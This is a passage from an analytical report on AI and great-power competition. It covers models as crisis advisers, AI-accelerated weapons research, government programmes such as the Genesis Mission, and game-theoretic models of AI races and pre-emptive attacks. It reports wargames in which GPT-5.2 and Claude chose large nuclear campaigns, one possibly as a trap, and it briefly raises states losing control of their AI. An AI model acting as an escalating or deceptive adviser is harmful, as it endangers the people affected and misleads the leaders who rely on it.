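At move 3, Belmont could abandon its troops in the town instead, which would leave it at −4. A planner who looks three moves ahead sees Belmont at +2 and recommends taking the town, while one who looks four moves ahead sees that it will end up at −6 or −4 and recommends staying put. Once in the town, Belmont will soon notice that the port is in danger, but by then it will have only bad choices.

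Belmont makes the same decision whether it looks one move ahead or three, but looking four moves ahead reverses that decision. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect deeper planning to increase what a state can do in sudden jumps. Extra computing power might achieve little until it lets a planner see past a common kind of trap.

A state can also risk little by setting a trap. Suppose Arden gains 4 if Belmont falls for it and loses 1 if Belmont doesn't. The trap is then worth setting whenever its chance of success is above one in five. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state might set such traps even if it did not want to escalate.

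The weakness in this argument is that a planner has to predict every move correctly. A chess computer knows all the legal moves, but a planner in this example might not foresee that an ally would send ships to defend Belmont's port, or that Arden's generals would refuse to attack it. If a model predicts each move correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four right only 41% of the time. Belmont could also avoid this trap without deep planning by making it a rule never to leave its port unguarded.

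Pruet and colleagues don't measure how far ahead any model can plan, and they leave open when AI will surpass people at strategy. Payne's games show how hard prediction is even one move ahead. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of the time, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this as a trap or reacted to the deadline.

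### Better understanding and less time

AI advice could make war less likely by helping leaders understand their opponents. A government that misreads a rival's defensive preparations may strike first out of fear. In November 1983, some Soviet officials worried that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. The organisers of such an exercise might learn from a model how it looks to Moscow.

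Understanding the danger of escalation doesn't guarantee restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive moves for preparations to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral between the two sides but chose a large nuclear campaign anyway. Pruet and colleagues add that better knowledge of a rival can encourage aggression, because a leader who is confident of winning has less reason to hold back.

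AI could also make war more likely by speeding up leaders' decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that crisis bargaining sometimes requires leaders to slow events down so that tempers can cool. In October 1962 many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on Cuba. He had almost a week to consider it before he announced a naval blockade instead. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons. A model given the same intelligence could have produced a persuasive case for the air strike within minutes, without accounting for those weapons.

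A leader who gets advice quickly can still wait before acting. Kennedy could have used the extra days to question the model's assumptions. But a leader who believes the other side is also getting answers in minutes may be afraid to wait, and then both sides lose the time they need to find mistakes.

An adviser could limit overconfidence by running the same question a hundred times on several models and showing the leader how the answers split. That would reveal unstable advice, though agreement wouldn't prove the advice was good. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

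On this evidence, models are better suited to preparing for negotiations that last months than to recommending action in a crisis that lasts hours. Officials in a trade negotiation can check a model's suggestion with experts, and a bad one usually leads to an embarrassing meeting, whereas in a nuclear crisis they may be unable to check the suggestion before acting or correct the mistake afterwards.

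## Weapons research and defence science

Governments hope that frontier models will help them develop weapons, sensors and defences sooner. Pruet and colleagues list advances that could upset a military balance, including radar-absorbing coatings, new ways to find submarines, and batteries that keep drones running longer. How much sooner these could arrive depends on how much of the work a model can do at a computer. Scientists can test a model's suggestions with repeatable experiments before anyone relies on them.

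### From an idea to a working detector

Suppose a navy wants a more sensitive magnetic detector for finding submarines. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can be used to measure very small disturbances. Known superconductors need heavy cooling, so one that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. The table divides an imaginary ten-year programme to develop such a detector into seven stages.

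| Stage | Years | What a model could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | Read the literature and propose materials | Agreeing on which ones to pursue |
| Simulation | 1 | Write the code and run it | Large calculations |
| Experiment | 2 | Choose samples and analyse measurements | Making, cooling and measuring the samples |
| Prototype | 2 | Design the electronics and housing | Machining parts and waiting for suppliers |
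| Testing | 2 | Plan sea trials and separate signals from noise | Getting ships, a target submarine and varied weather |
| Production | 1.5 | Schedule the work and spot defects | Building a factory and hiring skilled workers |
| Training | 0.5 | Run simulated exercises | Practice at sea |

Skipping tests could save a navy time, but it is dangerous. The US Navy had hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads before the United States entered the Second World War. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took until late 1943 to correct the faults.

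### What a tenfold speed-up saves

If a programme lasts T years, research takes up a share s of it, and AI makes that research k times faster, then

new length = T × (1 − s + s/k)

In the detector programme, the first three stages are research and take four of the ten years. If AI makes them ten times faster, they take 0.4 years, and the whole programme takes 6.4 years. The time saved depends heavily on how much of the programme is research.

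| Research as a share of a ten-year programme | Length if research is ten times faster | Length if research takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |

The 6.4-year estimate may be optimistic, because a model can't make a furnace heat a sample ten times faster. If only the idea and simulation stages speed up, the detector takes 8.2 years.

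The formula is too pessimistic in other ways. A good model might pick 20 promising samples where scientists would have made 100, which would reduce the total time spent on experiments without speeding up any single one. Better research can also save on construction. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, accounted for only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Most of the money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and the project built several kinds of plant partly because nobody knew which would work best.

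### Submarines and a century of science

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's 12 Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, would not yet have made its first deployment. Undersea sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

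The submarines show how slow construction can be. In April 2024, a navy review found that the first one was 12 to 16 months late, partly because suppliers were late with its bow section and turbine generators.

The same bottlenecks would slow the side building the detectors. If AI made 40% of the work in undersea sensing ten times faster, as in the detector programme, ten years would bring about 16 years of progress, compared with 100 if all the work were ten times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do at least 90% of the work to make the whole field ten times faster.

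The scenario assumes a century of scientific progress, but a navy would also need enough equipment to use it. Aircraft today usually have to pass within about a kilometre of a submarine to detect its magnetic field. If a new material raised that range to five kilometres, covering a patrol area of five million square kilometres with fixed sensors would take about 64,000 of them, or 12 years' output from a factory that made 100 a week. A navy could manage with far fewer if it followed submarines from their home ports or searched with drones.

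Pruet and colleagues found promising AI research on superconductors but no confirmed breakthrough. Still, making 16 years of progress in ten years would be a problem for submarines designed to serve for about 40 years, because navies can't easily replace their hulls. It could also weaken nuclear deterrence, depending partly on how well submarines could adapt.

### Proofs by the hundred

Frontier models have made their clearest scientific progress in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them. On 1 August, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released ten earlier results without giving the number of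 failures.

About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Checking a proof can now take longer than finding it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Four weeks after the release, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't match the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports that OpenAI was keeping a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which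 underlies particle physics, from the public while five physicists decided what to do with it.

Outsiders can't rerun the unreleased model either. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. Mathematicians can check the published proofs without access to the model.

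Most of these results have no obvious military use, but code-breaking is an exception. A method for breaking an encryption system is mathematical, and an agency can run it on computers it already owns. If research makes up 95% of a ten-year code-breaking project, making the research ten times faster cuts the project to under 18 months. Software for existing drones and missiles also avoids the need to build new hardware, although the armed forces still have to test it.

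### An enzyme and some measurements

In biology, AI can speed up a search without speeding up the experiments that follow. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents had found the system with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, work that Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But nobody knows what the system does, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and the research has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. If the search would have taken two months of a two-year project, finishing it in a day would shorten the project by about 8%.

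The discovery may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with Claude. Anthropic denies that the finding came from his work. While this is disputed, the case is weak evidence that models can make biological discoveries on their own.

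Few studies have measured AI's effect on research output, and one of the best known has been discredited. In 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. A study by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, found that researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted at least a third more papers afterwards. But faster writing alone could produce this increase, without any extra discoveries.

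The best evidence of faster research comes from AI development itself, where most experiments are computer programs. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which is far short of a tenfold speed-up. Materials scientists have to wait for samples, and weapons engineers have to wait for both samples and test ranges, so they should expect smaller gains from similar models.

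### Better predictions from wrong theories

Some forecasters expect much more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper estimates that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than now. The paper accepts that progress would speed up less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Experiments are also slow or expensive in many weapons programmes.

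Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more research effort will always bring more understanding. In a passage quoted by Pruet and colleagues, they warn that AI could slow science by improving the predictions of incorrect theories, because researchers might then keep those theories for longer. Ancient astronomers had this problem when they placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding more circles to their orbits.

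Nuclear weapons research is vulnerable to this error. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Its laboratories rely on simulations that they check against laboratory experiments and data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. A model trained on those simulations could predict their results very accurately and still be wrong about a warhead unlike any the laboratories had tested.

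There is some evidence that AI narrows research. A January 2026 study in *Nature* of 41 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but that AI-based research covered a narrower range of topics. Most of the AI-based papers used older kinds of AI, so the result may not apply to frontier models. A general model might broaden research by connecting fields whose specialists rarely read each other's work.

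### Robots in the laboratory

The counterargument is that AI and robots can remove the physical bottlenecks one at a time. In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. The laboratory can run all night without waiting for a scientist to read the measurements.

Researchers had built working robot chemists before the current frontier models existed. In 2023 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported that its robot chemist had used Martian meteorites to make a catalyst for producing oxygen from water. There were more than three million possible recipes, but the system needed only a few hundred experiments because it combined their results with simulations.

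The same year, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed this, arguing that the software had misread the measurements and that many of the materials were already known. Robots can make samples faster than scientists can reliably interpret the results.

Once research is ten times faster, the other four stages of the detector programme become the bottleneck. Research then takes only 0.4 of the programme's 6.4 years. Making it ten times faster again would save about four months, while doubling the speed of the other stages would save three years.

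Robots could do some of the physical work, such as machining parts or assembling sensors, but someone first has to build the robots and the factory. Some tests also need time to pass. Engineers can heat a battery to make it age faster, but they can't be sure it will last 20 years in a missile until some batteries have been stored for that long. A longer programme of automated testing could find more faults without delivering the weapon any sooner.

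### The Genesis Mission

The largest American attempt to speed up science with AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of the country's $1 trillion annual research spending within a decade. That would require productivity to grow about 7% a year. If research became twice as fast, the detector programme would take eight years instead of ten.

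In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave the programme several military tasks:

- speeding up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components, including large metal castings
- automating the testing of new materials for nuclear weapons
- tracing nuclear material, or the debris from an explosion, to its source

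These are plans, and the announcement doesn't give the share of the $5 billion that will go to weapons. Much of the published work is civilian. The largest of the first 278 projects is a three-year, $60 million effort to deliver nuclear energy facilities faster and more safely and cut their operating costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). National laboratories lead 87 of the projects and universities lead 168.

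In October the department awarded another $159 million to 12 projects. One, led by the physics laboratory Fermilab, aims to cut the time it takes to design chips for extreme cold and radiation from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Similar chips could be useful in military satellites, but a factory usually needs months to make a chip once it is designed.

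Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil also acknowledged that the laboratories still had to prepare much of their data for AI and upgrade their instruments. There is little public evidence so far that Genesis has sped up the delivery of any military component.

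Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If money did move from experiments to AI, the laboratories could have more ideas but less capacity to test them.

The weapons laboratories began working with AI companies before Genesis. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Livermore announced in July 2025 that it was making Claude available to about 10,000 staff. The laboratories have published little about how these models affect weapons work, much of which is secret.

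Factory capacity also limits the nuclear programme, and better design tools can't make up for unfinished plants. Congress has ordered the government to be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, each year by 2030, but officials have acknowledged since 2021 that they will miss the deadline.

### China's laboratories and factories

China has similar ambitions. Its science ministry and its main funder of basic research launched a programme on AI for science in March 2023. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 lists science first among six areas for AI and calls for faster discovery and better research facilities. The plan gives no total budget to compare with that of Genesis, and it mostly concerns civilian research.

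There is less evidence about Chinese weapons laboratories. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, had obtained advanced American chips at least a dozen times since 2020 despite export restrictions. The purchases show that the academy wanted computing power, but they don't show that it used frontier models to design weapons.

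China may be able to turn the same research into more equipment than the United States can, because it has more shipyards and electronics factories. A US naval intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. Most of that capacity builds commercial ships, and submarines need specialised yards, so the figure overstates China's military advantage.

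Suppose two states start the ten-year detector programme. The first state's AI makes research ten times faster, but the state builds and tests at the usual speed, so it finishes in 6.4 years. The second state's weaker AI only doubles the speed of research, but the state also builds and tests twice as fast, so it finishes in five years.

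## Which uses push states to compete

A navy might build a submarine detector only to guard its own ports. A rival that hides nuclear missiles at sea would still fear for its submarines, and might respond with more missiles or a detector of its own. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

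According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. How much a state fears this depends on what would happen to it if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that would survive can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could take a relaxed view of minor wars on the Continent. Austria couldn't wait, because it had strong neighbours and would already have been in danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions.

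Officials can also decide to race because they haven't considered that both sides could hold back. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### Relative gains and first movers

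A relative gain is a benefit to one state that leaves a rival worse off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's interest in relative gains as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how much the state minds its rival's strength. Suppose a new technology adds 6 to one state's capability and 10 to its rival's. If ψ is zero, the first state gains 6. If ψ is 0.8, it ends up 2 worse off, and would prefer that neither state had the technology. The formula treats capability as a single number, which hides the differences between uses. A government has little reason to mind a rival's faster passport office, but good reason to mind a rival that can switch off its power stations.

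A first-mover advantage is a benefit that goes to whoever gets a capability first, while those who follow get less of it or none. A use can harm a rival without giving the first mover much of a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and still obtained a nuclear deterrent. By contrast, finding a flaw in widely used software is worth little to a state if its rival has already found and repaired it.

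### Four tests for a use

Four questions help to separate the uses that give a state reason to outrun a rival from those it can copy later:

1. Does the use leave a rival worse off?
2. Does a state lose most of the benefit by coming second?
3. Does the use need the best model, or would last year's open-weight model do?
4. Must a rival who can't see the use assume the worst?

The questions and answers below are this report's own classification, not an established method. The answers about cyber operations rest on much better evidence than those about weapons research or advice to leaders.

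| Kind of work | Rival worse off? | Benefit lost by being second? | Best model needed? | Rival must assume the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil administration | No: faster permits in one country take nothing from another | No: an office that adopts a year late loses a year of savings | Mostly no: older models can sort comments and draft letters | No: a hidden chatbot in a tax office threatens nobody abroad |
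| Intelligence | Yes: the rival loses secrets | Partly: a convoy's route soon loses its value, but a submarine's design doesn't | Partly: an older model can sort messages, but inferring hidden facts may take the best | Yes: a state can't tell which of its messages a rival has understood |
| Cyber operations | Yes in an attack; repairs hurt a rival only by shutting it out | Mostly yes: others find and patch the same flaws, while an early intruder can stay | Yes against well-protected networks; older models can break into neglected ones | Yes: stockpiled flaws and hidden intruders leave little to see |
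| Military command | Yes: its forces face faster strikes | Partly: a gap matters if war comes before the follower catches up | Mostly no: data links and trained staff matter more | Partly: wars and exercises reveal the speed, but not how carefully people check |
| Advice to leaders | Sometimes: a better negotiator can win more at a rival's expense, but better understanding can help both | Mostly no: an adviser acquired later still helps in the next crisis | Unclear: nobody has shown how much further ahead better models can plan | Partly: outsiders can't see the advice, but they can see what the leader does |
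| Weapons research | Yes: a new sensor or weapon can undo a rival's defences | Often: a rival can copy or adapt, but may be exposed until it does | Probably for new discoveries, though factories decide how soon they matter | Yes: early research may need only a data centre, with no test range to photograph |

Cyber operations give states the strongest reason to compete now. Only the newest models broke into Britain's hardest simulated network, and a few months' lead can give a state lasting access to a rival's systems. Weapons research could matter more in the long run because it could threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but this is still a prediction. In military command, a state gains more from connecting its data and training its staff than from a slightly better model, so states compete mainly on adoption. Domestic surveillance uses the same tools as foreign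 intelligence but gives a state little reason to get ahead of a rival.

Secrecy makes the other pressures worse. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, so outsiders struggle to judge it. Governments then have to guess how advanced their rivals are, and a cautious defence ministry will tend to overestimate.

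General-purpose models make the uses in the table hard to separate. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one threshold first may reach many first. A government that pays for the best cyber model also gets one that writes good letters, and a rival can't tell from the purchase which use matters more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that this overlap makes ordinary arms control difficult because inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets.

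### When the state behind might attack

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple contest between two states. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly level. The follower, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. What the follower does depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly. They give no figures, but an invented example shows the logic. If an attack costs the follower A, and falling decisively behind would cost it L, it attacks when

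p × L > A

where p is the chance that waiting leaves it decisively behind. Let A be 20 and L be 100.

| How AI improves | Chance of falling decisively behind | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of attacking | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 10% | 10 | 20 | Wait |
| Abruptly | 50% | 50 | 20 | Attack |

The follower would attack if the chance exceeded 20%. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations, and ordinary in others. If the follower would lose 40 instead of 100 from a rival's narrow lead, the chance would have to exceed 50% before it attacked.

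The leader has a reason to stay ahead even if it fears nobody, because AI also brings economic benefits. But if it expects an attack, it might slow down or accept more inspection to convince the follower that the follower's chance of falling decisively behind is under 20%.

The model assumes that an attack succeeds, but a copy of the weights might survive in another data centre. If an attack has only an even chance of working, the break-even point in the example rises from 20% to 40%. Nuclear retaliation matters even more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States are unlikely to attack each other's data centres readily, since both have nuclear weapons. Leaders may also dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction. But the paper argues that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in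 1962, especially if they could see the rival's AI rapidly designing better versions of itself.

Sabotage could bring the follower much smaller losses. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage might not know whom to punish. If the follower loses only 5 by carrying out a deniable operation, and the operation works, it is worth attempting at any chance above 5%. States are therefore more likely to hack each other's AI laboratories than to bomb them.

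Pruet and colleagues' contest also leaves out what the leader would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a game in which the leader knows whether it would violate the follower's sovereignty, but the follower doesn't. Suppose the follower sees a 50% chance of falling decisively behind and a 30% chance that the leader would then exploit its advantage. The follower's expected loss from waiting is 15 instead of 50, so it waits. The leader can signal restraint before the follower decides, but the follower has little reason to believe a signal that an aggressive state could send just as easily.

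The assumption that the follower stays behind forever is also doubtful, because open-weight models trail closed ones by months. A follower that expects to catch up soon loses less by waiting, but it may feel pressure to act before a rival's temporary lead does permanent damage, for example by exposing the follower's submarines.

Finally, either state could lose control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an explosive improvement in AI would make this more likely, and that losing control could leave no human government with the advantage. If so, winning the race is worth less to the leader, and the follower has more to fear than subordination to the leader.

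### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors cut back on safety to finish first. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

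Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when both teams' capabilities are public than when neither is known. If two teams know neither capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/2e, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity and μ = 1, they choose half of full safety, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the two capabilities. With the same values, the average gap is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

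The same formulas give the other results for two teams with μ = 1.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to drop its precautions. Reducing enmity lowers the risk whatever the teams know. It also changes which kind of information is more dangerous, so that at half enmity, two teams that know everything run a lower risk than two that know only their own strength.

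The model assumes that whoever builds the first AI gets all the benefit and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Governments also know something about their own capabilities, so the case of complete ignorance doesn't apply to them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the actual danger, but the mechanism is plausible, since a state that learns its lead is only a few weeks has a reason to skip a month of testing.

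Two states might be safer with less information while they race, but with more once they want to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose internal progress stays hidden until they release a product. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by breaking an agreement to slow down before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

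Kreps goes further and argues that faster progress in AI could make relations between states more stable, if governments could track it through published tests and the amount of computing power each side uses. She thinks the danger lies in the long period when nobody knows how far a rival has got. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies to cut corners. He notes that companies used to hold back some models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Kreps's argument also depends on states disclosing their progress while they race, which is hard because the rival they are racing is the one from whom they have most to hide.

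### A race that neither side wants

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would serve two states' own interests to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant fields. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and find four possible situations:

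- Safe harmony: catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.
- Pre-emption: both race, because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Trust: each would pause if it could be confident that the other would too.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the follower races to overtake it.

A simplified version shows why trust matters. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win. If both race or both pause, they are equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if either state races and zero if both pause.

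| Rival's choice | Value of racing | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | −0.15C |

If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above about 2.3, meaning a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. But if the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be, because pausing alone doesn't prevent it.

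*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a bleaker conclusion on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If an attack costs I, has a chance π of destroying the rival's arsenal and otherwise brings retaliation that costs D, the prize V that would justify it is

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I = 10 and π = 0.5, increasing D from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 120 to 1,020. In the paper's AI race, a higher cost of disaster doesn't raise the necessary prize, because a state can't make the disaster less likely by waiting.

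The two papers differ mainly over whether the rival would also stop. Roussel and colleagues allow for a mutual pause, while the bleaker conclusion holds if the rival carries on. Which is closer to the truth could depend on how well rivals can monitor each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models companies, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies can't properly observe whether others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping another will stop first.

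Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed. Some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. The 15% figure combines answers to different survey questions. In the simplified version, if governments believed the risk was 1%, a catastrophe would have to be 49 times as bad as winning would be good before mutual restraint made sense.

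Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

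The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. In their fullest models, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player chose unsafe development in the next round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both patterns come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and the participants played for themselves, without a cabinet or an intelligence service to advise them. Still, the security dilemma would lead one to expect players to copy a rival's risks.

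### What governments say and fund

The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by declaring that the country was competing for "global dominance" in AI. The Pentagon wants new models to reach its staff within 30 days, and the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 requires the most advanced ones. This emphasis on the newest models makes sense for cyber operations and perhaps weapons research, but much less for the office work that most Pentagon staff do.

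The budget's priorities differ from those in the speeches. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, including about $9.4 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. Its 2025 contracts with the four frontier companies were worth at most $800 million in total. These figures are consistent with a government spending most on uses that pit its forces against a rival's, though armed forces would want drones even without an AI race. Spending on cyber operations and intelligence is largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether the money goes where the tests would predict.

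Private companies pay for most frontier AI development. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and put the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending in 2025 at several times that. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. American companies would therefore keep advancing frontier AI even if officials never raised competition with China.

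China's published plans put more weight on adoption. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. In its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Neither the State Council's targets nor the Central Committee's goal requires China to own the world's best model.

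But the Chinese government is still pursuing frontier AI. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the AI Plus plan also calls for more capable foundation models. A state-backed AI investment fund registered in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, and the third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials also care about adoption. In the July 2025 plan, the White House identified slow adoption in large organisations as a bottleneck.

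The difference is therefore one of emphasis, and China's emphasis may partly reflect necessity, since a country that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to get more out of the models it already has. Smaller powers have other priorities. Britain's January 2025 plan called for at least 20 times as much publicly controlled computing capacity by 2030, which would make it less dependent on other countries but wouldn't put it ahead of the United States or China.

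Competition can be just as intense when states have different aims. An American planner may see AI in Chinese factories as a way to produce more missiles, while a Chinese planner may see an unreleased American model as a cyber weapon. Each government can then justify a bigger programme by pointing to the area where it thinks it is behind.

### Whether rivalry reaches ordinary offices

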